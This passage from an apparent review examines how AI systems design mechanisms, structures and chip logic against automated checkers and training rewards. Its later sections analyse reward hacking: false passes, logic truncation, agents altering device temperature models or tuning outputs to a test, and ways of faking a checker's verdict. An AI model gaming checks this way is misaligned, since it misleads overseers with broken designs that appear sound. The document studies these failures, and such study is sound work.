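Newer models have done better on a different set of mechanisms. In *Can It Actually Work?*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave four models 46 tasks, from a wall hook and scissors to an alarm clock and a coin sorter. Each task describes what the mechanism must do but leaves the design open. For example, an alarm clock may run on a falling weight or a spring, and each needs a different test. An AI agent therefore adapts a fixed test plan to each design by identifying its controls, loads and outputs, without changing the geometry. A simulator runs the tests, and a separate check looks for parts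 that overlap during the motion.

| Model | All 46 mechanisms | The 15 most complex |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 32 | 5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 22 | 1 |
| Grok 4.6 | 19 | 0 |
| Kimi K3 | 14 | 0 |

The models could run these tests and revise their designs for up to three hours. GPT-6 Astra completed one of the 46 tasks when it had only the written requirements, and eight when it also had a simulator but had to choose its own tests. It completed 22 when it had tests of every required function and detailed reports of what had failed. When the reports showed only pass or fail, it completed none, though it gave up early on 43 tasks.

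Some faults appear only when all the parts work together. In the run where Astra chose its own tests, it simulated ten minutes of an alarm clock's timekeeping mechanism and tested the striker separately, but in the finished clock the hour wheel overlapped the alarm lever. Fable's gripper held an object once, but the object tipped over on release and the second grasp applied no force. The standard test found this fault because it required two cycles. At one stage, Grok's door latch passed all 15 functional tests even though it overlapped its faceplate, and only the geometry check caught the overlap.

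Contact between moving parts is slow to simulate. Simulating six seconds of a three-stage gear reducer with full tooth contact took 5,364 seconds, about an hour and a half, but the limit for a test was five minutes. Zhang and colleagues therefore allow a simplified model that transmits the rotation without calculating tooth contact. In their example, it took about an eighth of the time per step. But badly shaped teeth don't affect the motion in such a model, so the geometry check has to find them.

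The pass counts could be too low or too high. An evaluation that didn't finish counts as a failure, even if the mechanism would work. The simulation also only approximates friction and leaves out most manufacturing variation, so a mechanism that passes could still jam. Zhang and colleagues 3D-printed and operated a few prototypes, but only as examples.

### Building codes as rules

Building design has a large body of written rules with legal force. Many architects and engineers now keep a design as a building information model, a 3D model in which every wall, door and beam is an object with properties such as its material and fire rating. Automated code checking compares these objects with the clauses of the building code. Language models have made it much easier to turn clauses into rules that software can run, according to the literature review by Luo, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-driven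 closed-loop multi-agent large language model framework ...*

Some clauses translate into rules much better than others:

| Kind of clause | Example | What software can do |
|---|---|---|
| A limit on a measurable property | A beam may sag by at most 1/250 of its span | Calculate the value and compare it |
| A limit that depends on layout and use | No bedroom may be more than a set distance from an exit | Measure the route, if the model identifies bedrooms and exits |
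| A general aim | Ventilation must be adequate | Refer the question to a person |

Luo and colleagues' software checks the first clause, which allows a beam with a 6-metre span to sag by up to 24 mm. The third clause needs judgement because engineers can reasonably disagree about what is adequate. A rule writer can replace "adequate" with a number, but the software may then reject an unusual design that achieves the clause's aim without meeting that number.

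Missing data can prevent software from checking even a simple numerical rule. Suppose the code requires a door to resist fire for 30 minutes, but the building model gives no rating for it. The software may raise a false alarm if it reports a violation, or pass a door that violates the code if it skips the check. The safest response is to list the door as unchecked, but a person then has to find the rating. The problem is harder to notice if the designer drew the door as a plain opening, because the software then has no door to check.

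### AI-generated structures

Luo and colleagues also measured how often AI-generated structures comply with such rules. DeepSeek V4 chose the dimensions and materials for 44 beams, trusses and frames. Software ran a finite element analysis of each design and compared the results with limits on deflection, stress and slenderness. In a single attempt, 56.8% of the designs complied. With a repair loop, in which the software reported the size of each violation and what to change, 98.6% complied.

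| Structure | Complied in one attempt | Complied with repair loop |
|---|---|---|
| Beam supported at both ends | 100% | 100% |
| Beam fixed at one end | 100% | 100% |
| Beam over several supports | 55.6% | 100% |
| Truss | 0% | 100% |
| Frame | 0% | 93.3% |

About six failures in 440 runs remained after repair, all of them frames. The loop couldn't fix these because their basic layout was at fault, and it could change only the sizes and materials of the members. The system marked these designs as failed instead of passing them on.

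The 98.6% pass rate comes from the same checker that guided the repairs, so it doesn't show how many of the structures an independent engineer would accept. The paper is also inconsistent about the initial designs. Its description of the test cases lists 8 of the 12 beams supported at both ends as initially undersized, but its results show all 12 passing on the first attempt.

A code check also depends on a correct model of the structure. In *Agentic Large Language Models for Automated Structural Analysis of 3D Frame Systems* (2026), general-purpose language models wrote scripts for the analysis program SAP2000. The program could import 4% of GPT-5.4's scripts and 47% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's, and some of Gemini's frames lacked many of their girders. In *Automating Structural Analysis Across Multiple Software Platforms Using Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-5.2 wrote scripts for another program,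 OpenSees, and 51% of them ran. Some scripts connected members wrongly or left out points where members should meet.

A script that describes an incomplete frame is more dangerous than one that doesn't run, because the program may calculate plausible stresses for the wrong building and the engineer may not notice. To prevent this, Luo and colleagues' system shows the user a preview of the structure, supports and loads before the analysis. However, their experiments used automated responses in place of a real user's, so the results don't show how many errors people would catch.

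### Sleipner A

Human engineers made an error of this kind in designing Sleipner A, a Norwegian gas platform. It was to stand on a concrete base with 24 hollow cells, each 12 metres across. In August 1991, before the platform was complete, a cell wall failed and the base sank in a fjord. A report by the Norwegian research institute SINTEF puts the total loss at about $700 million.

The wall failed at a tricell, a triangular piece of concrete where the cells meet. The designers had modeled the tricell inaccurately in NASTRAN, a finite element program. According to SINTEF, their analysis underestimated the shear stresses, which make one part of the concrete slide past another, by 47%. The true stresses were therefore about 1.9 times the calculated ones (1 / 0.53), so the design would have needed a safety factor of almost two to absorb this error alone.

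Canadian Consulting Engineer's *Failure of an Offshore Platform* explains that the wall had no stirrups, the steel bars that strengthen concrete against shear, where it failed because the analysis had seriously underestimated the load there. The tricell could have withstood about 20 metres more water if the stirrups had continued higher up the wall, or if certain other bars had been half a metre longer. *Lessons to be Learned from the Sleipner Accident* (1997) attributes the failure to both the inaccurate analysis and the poor arrangement of the reinforcement.

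After the accident, the builder commissioned full-scale tests of eight sections, which confirmed the cause, according to Draugen Industriminne's *The Sleipner sinking and Draugen* (2018). Luo and colleagues use a cheaper check, requiring their analysis software to reproduce ten standard cases with known answers to within 1% to 3%. This can reveal a faulty program, but not a poor model of a new structure.

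### Comparison with electronics

Mechanical and structural checkers don't do better overall, although building codes and physical prototypes give these fields some advantages.

| Field | Written rules | Reference for a new design | Simulating behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip layout | Detailed for one factory's process, but not about function | Yes, the netlist | Slower once it includes parasitics |
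| Digital logic | Mostly about how the code is written | Usually none | Cheap per test, but there are too many inputs to try them all |
| Circuit boards | Pin types and track geometry | The schematic, for the layout only | Needs a model of every component |
| Mechanical parts | General limits that vary with the process | Usually none | Cheap for a simple load, expensive for moving contact |
| Buildings | Many, including rules on strength and fire safety | Usually none | Cheap for simple frames, but depends on the assumed loads |

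Chip layout has the most complete rules on manufacturability because one factory writes them for one process. IHP's minimal set has 112 rules, whereas Singh and colleagues used three for mechanical parts that a workshop might mill, cast or print. Building codes are less precise about geometry but cover more of a design's function. For example, they limit how far a beam may sag in use, and DRC has no equivalent rule. Passing a structural code check can therefore mean more than passing DRC, if the loads and the analysis are right.

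A mechanical designer usually goes straight from a specification to a shape, with no counterpart to the netlist that LVS uses. *Vibe Building* (2026) criticises existing tests of AI structural design because they check for known answers instead of evaluating open-ended designs.

Simulation is the most useful substitute for a reference in all these fields, and it exposes similar failures in each. The boards in *EDA Bench* and the gearboxes in *CAD-bench* often built successfully but failed when a simulator tested their function. Digital logic is the easiest to simulate. Mechanical simulation has to approximate friction, contact and materials, but a designer can often print a small mechanism and try it. Trying out a circuit board requires another manufacturing run, and nobody can build a trial version of a whole offshore platform.

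## How are checkers used as training rewards, and what do they improve?

Reinforcement learning needs a score for every design a model produces in training, which can be tens of thousands. *ChipSeek* (Chen, Chang and colleagues, 2025) trained Verilog-writing models on 8,453 tasks with eight attempts at each, so one pass meant scoring about 68,000 designs. A simulator can check that many, though no engineering team could. In *QiMeng-SALV* (2025), a similar project, simulating a design took 0.04 seconds on average.

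Most of the systems in this section are open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters that write register-transfer level (RTL) code. They are much weaker than the leading models, but they are useful for studying rewards because researchers can train the same model with different rewards and compare the results.

### From a check result to a training signal

A language model writes a design one token at a time and gives every possible next token a probability. Training changes these probabilities. A common method is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), and one round of it works like this:

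1. The model gets a task, such as writing an 8-bit counter, and samples several different designs for it.
2. The checking tools give each design a reward r. In the simplest case, r is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure.
3. A program compares each reward with the others in the group and calculates the design's advantage: A = (r − mean) / standard deviation.
4. The training software makes the tokens of designs with a positive advantage more likely and those of designs with a negative advantage less likely. The size of the advantage determines how strong the push is, and a limit on each step stops one batch from changing the model too much.

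If all the designs in a group pass, or all of them fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that group. *EARL* (Shi and Gao, 2025) therefore uses only groups with mixed results. *VeriReason* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) removes tasks in advance if the base model nearly always solves or nearly always fails them.

### A false pass among four designs

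Suppose the model samples four designs for an 8-bit counter, which should count from 0 to 255 and start again. One of them has only seven bits, so it starts again after 127. The testbench resets the counter so often that the count never reaches 127, and the design passes.

| Design | Reward | Advantage | Advantage with a perfect checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't compile | 0 | −1 | −0.58 |
| Counts down | 0 | −1 | −0.58 |
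| Works | 1 | +1 | +1.73 |
| Has only seven bits | 1 | +1 | −0.58 |

The mean and standard deviation of the four rewards are both 0.5, which gives advantages of −1, −1, +1 and +1. Training therefore reinforces the faulty seven-bit counter as much as the working one. The false pass also weakens the reinforcement of the working design, whose advantage would have been +1.73 if the testbench had caught the fault.

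The effect is worse if none of the four designs works and only the seven-bit counter passes, because it then gets the full +1.73. A perfect checker would have rejected all four, and the group would have dropped out of training. On tasks that are too hard for the model, false passes may therefore be the only passes it learns from.

A single false pass does little damage because each training step is small. A checker's random errors also partly cancel out over many groups. A fault that the tests always miss is more serious, since training rewards it every time it appears.

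### What earns the reward

In Chen and colleagues' method, a design has to compile, pass a testbench and synthesize into gates before the software measures its power, performance and area (PPA). A design that fails one check earns no reward from the later ones. For power, delay and area, the reward is the reference design's value divided by the new design's, so a circuit with half the area of the reference gets an area reward of 2. The software calculates a separate advantage for each reward and takes their weighted sum. The weights on compilation and the other basic checks decrease as the model learns to pass them.

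With this chain, a false pass can earn a higher reward than a working design. The broken seven-bit counter needs less hardware than the working eight-bit one. If their PPA rewards are 1.2 and 1, and the two rejected designs get 0, the PPA advantages are +1.17 for the broken counter and +0.81 for the working one. Both have the same advantage for function, so the broken counter has the higher overall advantage.

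Wang and colleagues use testbenches with at least 100 sets of inputs. A design that passes earns 2 points. One that fails but has valid syntax earns between 0.1 and 1.1 points, depending on how closely its code structure resembles a reference.

Shi and Gao use the strictest functional check. A design that doesn't compile earns no reward, and one with the right module name and connections earns part of it. A design earns the full reward only if Yosys proves it equivalent to a reference design. (Their introduction refers to testbench outcomes instead, so the paper is not fully consistent.) The proof rules out false passes caused by untested inputs. But when Yosys fails to find a proof for a working design, training pushes the model away from that design.

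In *VERIRL*, Teng, Pan and colleagues (2025) replaced the direct check with a second language model. They collected 53,000 problems, had GPT-4o-mini write five to ten testbenches for each, and ran sample designs through them. They then trained the second model on about 240,000 pairs of designs to give the higher score to the design with the higher pass rate. During reinforcement learning, this model scores each new design without running it. A false pass can now occur because the testbenches miss a fault or because the second model wrongly predicts their result.

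*QiMeng-SALV* uses the code in its training data as the reference. It feeds the same random inputs to the reference and to each generated module, then compares their outputs one signal at a time. If one module gets a signal right and another gets it wrong, the two form a training pair. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) then makes the better version of that signal's code more likely and the worse version less likely.

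All of these rewards depend on references or tests, which AI models often write. In Chen and colleagues' data, GPT-5 wrote each testbench after seeing the code, and a filter kept only the pairs in which the code passed. If GPT-5 missed a mistake in the code, it could write a testbench that counted the wrong output as correct, and training would then reward the mistake. Shi and Gao used GPT-4 to generate the specification, the design and the testbench, then filtered them with a compiler, the testbench and an AI grader. If a wrong design still got through, training would reward the model for producing designs proven equivalent to it.

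### What the rewards improved

All five systems first went through supervised training, in which the model imitates example designs. The table shows how much each later stage raised the share of first attempts that pass the benchmark's testbench. The first four rows are for the human-written tasks in VerilogEval, and the last is for RTLLM v1.1.

| Study | What decides the reward for function | Training tasks | Base model | After supervised training | After training on rewards |
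|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Testbenches written by GPT-5 | 8,453 | 27.8% | 34.7% | 62.2% |
| Wang and colleagues | Testbenches with at least 100 inputs | 1,892 | 23.9% | 43.4% | 47.9% |
| Teng and colleagues | A model trained on testbench results | About 21,000 | 31.0% | 42.1% | 69.3% |
| Shi and Gao | Formal equivalence checking | Not given | 4.9% | Not given | 49.6% |
| *QiMeng-SALV* | Signals compared on random inputs | 135,000 | 30.1% | 48.3% | 62.6% |

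The models in the first three rows all started from the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder, so their base-model scores, in the third column from the right, should be the same. They range from 23.9% to 31.0%, presumably because the groups used different prompts and settings. The reported scores differ much more for DeepSeek-Coder, the base model in Shi and Gao's row. Shi and Gao list it at 4.9% and Chen and colleagues at 30.2%, so the gain over the base model is either 45 points or 19. The gain over supervised training better measures the reward's effect, and Shi and Gao report 5.2 points.

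By that measure, the gains range from about 5 to 27 points. The studies differ in data, supervised training and update rules, so the table can't show which reward is best. For example, the equivalence reward has one of the smallest gains, but nobody trained the same model on the same tasks with a testbench reward for comparison.

Experiments within a single study are more informative. Chen and colleagues retrained their model several times, leaving out one reward each time, and tested it on RTLLM v2.0. They measured energy times delay times area relative to the human-written reference, where lower is better.

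| Rewards used | First attempts that pass | Circuit cost |
|---|---|---|
| All | 71.4% | 0.81 |
| All except function | 57.1% | 1.37 |
| All except PPA | 70.0% | 1.91 |

The model mostly improves at what the checker measures. When trained without the reward for power, performance and area (PPA), it passed almost as often, but its circuits had more than twice the PPA cost. Supervised training raised the share of RTLLM v2.0 tasks that Qwen2.5-Coder solved within five attempts from 53.1% to 68.5%, but it also raised the average PPA cost of the working circuits from 1.04 to 1.31. Training on rewards then raised the share solved to 84.1% and lowered the average cost to 0.88.

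### Was the final test stronger than the reward?

These studies all measured functional correctness with the benchmark's testbenches, the same kind of check used in training. The benchmark tasks differed from the training tasks and other people had written the tests, so the gains are more than memorised answers or quirks of particular testbenches. But both sets of testbenches try a limited number of inputs and are likely to miss faults that appear only on rare ones. If training makes such faults more common, the benchmark score can still rise.

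Training tests can be very short. Chen and colleagues asked GPT-5 for at least ten test cases per design. Ten random tests have a 4% chance of finding a fault that affects one input in 256, and 100 random tests have a 32% chance. GPT-5 chooses its inputs deliberately, so its tests probably do better on obvious cases such as zero.

Shi and Gao used proofs as the training reward but testbenches, a weaker check, for the final test. Testbench results can't show the main benefit one would expect from training with proofs, which is fewer faults on untried inputs. VerilogEval and RTLLM both come with reference designs, so any of these groups could have run an equivalence check against them on the designs that passed.

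The best evidence from a stronger test comes from Collini and colleagues, who scored VeriReason by equivalence checking and found a marginal advantage. This is consistent with the worry that some of the gain is false passes, although the tasks also differed.

The PPA gains have been better tested. Chen and colleagues trained with one library of logic gates and open-source synthesis software, then measured the circuits with three other libraries and a commercial synthesis tool. The average cost stayed between 0.76 and 0.82 of the reference in every setting. The gains therefore don't depend on one tool's measurements, but only a testbench had approved the circuits.

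### Credit for designs that fail

A reward of 1 or 0 is hard to learn from when the model rarely succeeds, because most groups of sampled designs contain no pass. Partial credit lets the model learn from those groups, but it also rewards designs that fail the check.

Wang and colleagues' formula shows both effects. Suppose one design doesn't compile, one compiles but looks nothing like the reference, one is a near copy of the reference with a comparison reversed, and one passes. Their rewards might be 0, 0.3, 1.0 and 2.0, which gives advantages of −1.07, −0.68, +0.23 and +1.53. Training then makes the reversed comparison slightly more likely. If the passing design were replaced by another poor one with a reward of 0.3, the near copy would be the best of the group, with an advantage of +1.63. Rewarding near copies may help a beginner model write code of roughly the right shape, but similarity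 to the reference is a poor measure of function, because a single reversed sign can ruin an otherwise identical design and a working design may look completely different.

*QiMeng-SALV* reports the clearest experiment on how to give partial credit. Some of its preferred designs were fully correct, while others had at least one correct output signal and at least one wrong one. The experiment compared training on each group separately with training on both together. It also compared updates that strengthened the whole design with updates that strengthened only the part that produces the correct signal.

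| Preferred designs | Code that the update strengthens | RTLLM v1.1 | RTLLM v2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully correct | Whole design | 57.4% | 57.1% |
| Partly correct | Whole design | 56.0% | 54.7% |
| Both | Whole design | 55.3% | 55.9% |
| Partly correct | Correct signal only | 56.6% | 54.1% |
| Both | Correct signal only | 62.6% | 62.0% |

Adding partly correct designs to the fully correct ones lowered the pass rate when the training update reinforced all their code, including the mistakes. When the update reinforced only the code behind the correct signal, the combined data gave the best result, about 5 points above fully correct designs alone. Some of that improvement may have come from the narrower update rather than the added designs, because no run applied that update to fully correct designs alone. The approach suits hardware better than ordinary software because a program can often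 separate the logic behind one output of a hardware design from the rest.

*StepPRM-RTL* (Vijayaraghavan, Nitsure and colleagues, 2026) rewards the individual steps of a design. It divides each reference design into edits, such as declaring the connections or adding the reset, and pairs each edit with a written reason. A second model learns to score such steps. With these scores, 85.7% of first attempts passed on VerilogEval, compared with 78.1% when training relied only on compiling and simulating the finished code. For VHDL, another hardware description language, the figures were 78.6% and 70.9%.

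Part of the step score measures similarity to the reference code. The pass rate was highest when this part had a moderate weight. Vijayaraghavan and colleagues attribute the drop at larger weights to correct but unusual steps losing credit.

Teng and colleagues went furthest in rewarding failed designs. When a design does badly in its testbenches, their system has a model produce repaired versions and gives the original their average score. In one example, a design passed 3 of 10 tests because its reset acted immediately instead of waiting for the clock, and moving one condition fixed it. The rescoring is meant to give nearly correct designs like this one more credit than their own test results would. Adding it to plain reinforcement learning raised the pass rate on VerilogEval from 53.2% to 65.3%, a larger effect than the other two studies found. But rescoring also produced many more training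 pairs, so the extra data may account for much of the gain.

Partial credit seems to help if it rewards something the tools have verified, such as a correct signal, and if a full pass always earns more. The experiments measured these gains only by testbench scores, so they don't show whether partial credit leads to more false passes.

### When nearly all the reward is for efficiency

Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Alpha-RTL*, train a model on one design at a time. The goal is to find a better version of an existing circuit. The model, Qwen3-8B, sees the reference design with its measured area, delay and power, and has to write one for which the product of these figures is lower. Over 100 rounds of training it makes 1,600 attempts or more. The reward is

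r = 0.1 × syntax + 1 × function + 10 × PPA

where the PPA term is the reference's product divided by the new design's. As in ChipSeek, a design that fails one stage gets nothing from the later ones.

| Design | Reward |
|---|---|
| Compiles but fails the testbench | 0.1 |
| Passes, same PPA product as the reference | 11.1 |
| Passes, half the product | 21.1 |
| Passes, a tenth of the product | 101.1 |

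Function has a small weight in the reward, but a design that fails the testbench also loses its PPA (power, performance and area) reward, and so nearly all of its total. Faults that the testbench misses carry no penalty, because nothing else in the reward checks correctness. The PPA reward grows without limit as the circuit gets smaller, faster or less power-hungry, so the model gains from leaving out any logic that the testbench doesn't exercise.

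The main industrial example is a block from the XuanTie C910, an open-source processor. The block takes two 24-bit numbers and a mode signal and estimates where the first 1 will appear in the result of adding or subtracting them. Zhou and colleagues left power out of the reward for this block. The best version, from the best run, reduced the area from 1,553 to 1,051 square micrometres and the delay from 2,191 to 1,315 picoseconds, so the product of the two fell by 59.4%. In four repeats, the average best reward corresponds to a reduction of about 52% in that product.

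The testbench for this block compares each candidate with the original on about 1,050 inputs, including many edge cases chosen for this type of circuit. The test is careful, but it covers only about one in 540 billion of the block's 2^49 possible inputs, so Zhou and colleagues are wrong to describe passing it as functional equivalence. A formal tool could probably have proved or disproved equivalence quickly, because the block is small and has no memory.

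This design is also worth checking because of how its published code handles six "valid" signals. The connections that should carry them out of smaller blocks are empty, and the design reads the signals directly from inside those blocks. Simulators accept this, but not all synthesis tools fully support it. If the synthesis software treated the six signals as unconnected, it would have removed logic and measured a smaller circuit than the one that passed the testbench. Simulating the synthesized gates would show whether that happened, but the paper's acceptance test simulates only the RTL.

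The results on RTLLM v2.0 also need caution. For the 44 designs that all the compared methods completed, the geometric mean of the PPA product was 0.349 of the reference. The median is higher, at about 0.53, because a few extreme values pull the mean down. An 8-bit adder, for example, ended at 0.014. A real improvement of that size would mean cutting area, delay and power each to about a quarter of the reference, which is hard to believe for such a simple circuit. The timing software reported a delay of zero for a few designs, which distorts the product, but the paper doesn't identify them.

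A model can also save hardware by ignoring part of the specification. Chen and colleagues asked for a bit-shifting circuit built from a specific type of switching block. Their model instead described the shifting behaviour directly and let the synthesis tool choose the gates, which reduced the area by 13.3%. The testbench compares outputs, so the model lost no reward for leaving out the blocks. Leaving them out was probably a good decision in this case, but the reward would have been the same if the engineer had needed them for another reason.

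### Rewards from geometry

Circuit-board routing offers a different kind of reward, because the schematic already lists every connection the tracks must make. Researchers have built a training environment inside KiCad in which an agent draws tracks with the program's commands and gets feedback from the design rule check (DRC). An agent trained there only on artificial boards performed almost as well as conventional routing software on real ones. The reward has to include completed connections as well as rule violations, because a board with no tracks breaks no spacing rules. The agent still learns to route whatever schematic it receives, even an incorrect one.

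For mechanical parts, the obvious reward is the overlap between the generated solid and a reference, scored from 0 to 1. This score rises gradually as a shape improves, so a model can learn from it easily, but small faults hardly affect it. The faulty drone frame from Barkley and colleagues' tests would have received a nearly perfect score.

### Training compared with guided revision

A checker can also improve designs without any training. In PCBSchemaGen, for example, the model uses error messages to revise its design, but its weights don't change. If the checker wrongly passes a design, only that design is affected, whereas a mistake learned in training can show up in later tasks, including tasks that have no checker.

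*Alpha-RTL* combines the two methods. It keeps the best designs, shows them to the model with their measurements and prompts it to improve on them, while also updating the model. On the processor block, the untrained model made 3,200 independent attempts and none passed the testbench. With training but without reusing earlier designs, the best reduction was 13.3%. Adding reuse raised it to between 32.5% and 59.4%, depending on the settings. Zhou and colleagues didn't test an untrained model that could revise its earlier designs, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement required training.

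With this combination, a broken design that passes the functional test can also affect later designs in two ways. The training update makes the model more likely to write similar code, and the design can enter the collection of best designs. If it does, the next prompt includes it as a design that passed the functional test, with an instruction to write a version with a lower PPA product.

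## What happens when an AI optimises against a checker?

A checker that works well on a careful engineer's designs can do much worse when an AI system keeps submitting designs until one passes, or trains on the checker's results. The rules are the same, but both processes select designs for passing, so the designs that come out are no longer a typical sample.

### Retrying until a design passes

Suppose a model writes 1,000 drafts. Of these, 50 work and pass the checker, 50 are broken but pass anyway, and 900 are broken and rejected. The checker has caught 900 of the 950 broken drafts, or about 95%, but half of the 100 drafts it accepted are broken.

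Now let the model retry each task until the checker accepts something. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an exact formula for the chance of ending up with a working design after N independent attempts:

success = (a / s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

Here *s* is the chance that a draft passes, and *a* is the chance that it both passes and works. In this example, *s* is 0.10 and *a* is 0.05.

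| Attempts allowed | Ends with an accepted design | Accepted and works | Accepted but broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 65% | 33% | 33% |
| 50 | 99.5% | 49.7% | 49.7% |

Retrying raises the chance of getting a working design about tenfold, but not above a / s, which is 50%, however many attempts the model gets. A manager who watches only the pass rate would see it climb from 10% to nearly 100% and might conclude that the problem was solved.

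Real tasks differ in difficulty, which makes the result worse. Suppose half the tasks are easy and half are hard. On easy tasks 50% of drafts work, and on hard tasks 1% do. In both groups, another 5% of drafts are broken but pass the checker. After one attempt at each task, about 16% of the accepted designs are broken. If the model keeps trying until every task has an accepted design, 46% are broken, including 9% of the easy ones and 83% of the hard ones. The share rises because the extra attempts go mostly to hard tasks, where most designs that pass are broken.

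*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) found this pattern in Python programming tasks. The study used each benchmark's original tests to accept programs, and a much larger set of tests to check whether the accepted programs were correct. Weaker models produced more false passes, and some of them couldn't match a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited retries. When false passes were penalised, the best number of attempts was often below 10, even if computing was free. It was zero for a weak enough model and a high enough penalty. A cheap model with a checker and many retries is therefore a poor substitute for a better model, unless the checker is very good.

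A model that reads error messages isn't making independent attempts, so the formula doesn't apply to it directly. In PCBSchemaGen, messages that named the faulty pin raised the pass rate well above that of blind retries, and many of those repairs were surely real. But *Agentic Hardware Design as Repository-Level Code Evolution* (2026), which describes a system that revises RTL from tool feedback, warns that an agent with full access to the feedback may fit its code to the failures it has seen, or to quirks of the evaluator, without implementing the intended behaviour.

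### What training does to the odds

Reinforcement learning changes which designs the model writes in the first place. Many training methods balance the reward against a penalty for moving away from the original model, so that the model doesn't forget how to write sensible code. A number called β sets the strength of the penalty. If training reaches the best balance between the two, the new probability of each design is

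new probability = old probability × exp(r / β) / Z

where r is the design's reward and Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Before training, the same model produces 5% working designs, 5% false passes and 90% rejects. The reward is 1 for a pass and 0 for a rejection, and β is 0.1. Training multiplies the weight of every accepted design by exp(10), about 22,000, so the pass rate rises from 10% to 99.96%. Working designs and false passes earn the same reward, so, as with retries, their ratio doesn't change and half of the accepted designs are still broken.

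The result changes if the broken designs alone get a small bonus of 0.5. Their odds relative to the working designs then grow by a factor of exp(0.5 / 0.1) = exp(5), about 148, so more than 99% of accepted designs are broken. The share of all the model's designs that work falls from 5% before training to about 0.7% afterwards, although almost every design then passes the checker.

The next table gives the broken share of accepted designs for other bonuses and other values of β, starting from one half.

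| Bonus for broken designs | β = 0.1 | β = 0.5 | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 73% | 55% | 52% |
| 0.2 | 88% | 60% | 55% |
| 0.5 | 99.3% | 73% | 62% |

A larger β limits the damage but also limits what the model learns. With β at 1 and no bonus, the pass rate rises only from 10% to 23%.

Optimisation can make rare false passes common. If only one accepted design in 1,000 is broken at the start, a bonus of 0.5 with β at 0.1 raises the broken share to 13%, and a bonus of 1 raises it to 96%. Tests on the original model's output would have found almost no false passes.

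These figures describe an endpoint that real training may never reach. Training runs stop early, and methods such as GRPO rescale the rewards within each group. A model also can't learn from a faulty design that it never produces. The formula still gives the direction of the change. Equal rewards preserve the mix of sound and broken designs, while even a small reward advantage for broken ones compounds.

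### How an efficiency bonus can favour broken designs

A reward for power, performance and area (PPA) can favour broken circuits. The area reward from Chen and colleagues, for example, is higher for the broken seven-bit counter than for the working one. If the broken counter needs seven-eighths of the reference area, it scores 8/7, or about 1.14, while a working counter of the usual size scores 1. With that reward at full weight and β at 0.1, optimisation multiplies the odds of the broken counter relative to the working one by about 4. If the two were equally common among accepted designs before, the broken one would make up about 81% of the two combined afterwards.

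A working design can also earn the bonus by using a more efficient circuit, and this probably accounts for much of the PPA improvement in published work. But if the testbench doesn't exercise some of that circuit's logic, a broken design can copy the circuit without that logic, and it will be smaller and still pass. The smallest design that passes is therefore likely to be broken, unless the tests exercise everything the product needs. The risk grows with the weight on efficiency, which in Zhou and colleagues' reward is ten times the weight on function.

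*GateTruth* (2026), an audit of benchmarks for RTL design, treats this as a known form of attack called logic truncation. On several of its own tasks, where an agent has to improve a circuit without changing its behaviour, an equivalence check guards against the attack up to a limited depth. The task that asks for a smaller area relies on a hidden testbench instead, and the paper discloses the missing equivalence check as a gap in the task's design.

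### Three routes to an undeserved pass

An AI system can make a design pass when it should fail by exploiting a gap in the rules, changing the test conditions, or interfering with the checker or its report.

When a design passes because of a gap in the rules, the checker runs as its makers intended and the submitted file is what it appears to be. Examples include the seven-bit counter and a program that gives the right answers only for the inputs in the test. This can happen without the AI system knowing it has done anything wrong. NIST, the US standards agency, takes a similar view of cheating in AI evaluations. The validity of a measurement depends on whether a solution violates the evaluator's intent, regardless of what the model intended.

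An AI can make a design look good by changing the test conditions so that they no longer match the ones the design has to work in. During the development of *Long-Horizon Analog Design Bench* (2026), a set of 50 circuit design tasks, reviewers found agents trying to alter the temperature coefficients in the foundry's device models, which describe how components change as they warm up. If an agent set these to zero, a voltage source that drifts badly with temperature would look stable. Yoshioka's helper agent did something related when it tuned the converter's output values to the test result. An engineer could get the same effect by relaxing the clock constraint before a timing run.

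Interference means altering or faking the verdict without changing the design or the test conditions. An agent might overwrite the function that measures run time, edit the expected results, or write a report of a test it never ran.

Rerunning the check on a clean copy of the tools exposes changed conditions and most interference. It does not expose a gap in the rules, because the design also passes on the clean copy.

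### Checkerboards and an evolved circuit

Engineers encountered the first of these problems long before language models. In topology optimisation, software divides a region into small elements and selects which should contain material, usually to get the stiffest structure for a given weight. It scores each design using finite element analysis. With simple four-cornered elements, the software often fills part of the structure with a checkerboard of solid and empty squares.

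A real checkerboard would be nearly useless, because the solid squares touch only at their corners and would bend there like hinges. The simplified model lets squares pass forces through a shared corner point, so it greatly overestimates the pattern's stiffness. *Checkerboard Patterns in Layout Optimization* (Díaz and Sigmund, 1995) traced the patterns to this numerical error. The optimiser had found the arrangement whose stiffness its model overestimated most. An engineer can spot a checkerboard at a glance, but not a missing piece of logic in several hundred lines of Verilog.

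A physical test can also have gaps. In *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (1996), Adrian Thompson used an evolutionary algorithm to configure a small area of a programmable chip, 10 cells by 10, to tell a 1-kilohertz tone from a 10-kilohertz one without a clock. The algorithm loaded each candidate onto the real chip, measured its output, and bred the next generation from the best. After several thousand generations, the circuit did the task almost perfectly.

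Some cells in the final circuit had no wired path to the output, yet the circuit worked less well when Thompson disabled them. It evidently relied on physical side effects of that particular chip. Its performance also dropped when Thompson moved it to another part of the chip or took it outside the temperature range in which it evolved. The circuit passed its test, and the test used real hardware, so there was no simulation error to exploit. But the test covered one place on one chip under a narrow range of conditions, so it did not select for circuits that worked anywhere else.

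### Optimising an estimate

The final check on a chip design often takes too long to run on every attempt, so designers optimise a quick estimate of it. Google's work on chip placement started a long dispute about one such estimate. In *A Graph Placement Methodology for Fast Chip Design*, Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues (2021) trained a model to position a chip's large blocks, such as memories. The reward was a proxy cost, which combines estimates of wire length, wire congestion and how densely the blocks and cells fill each area.

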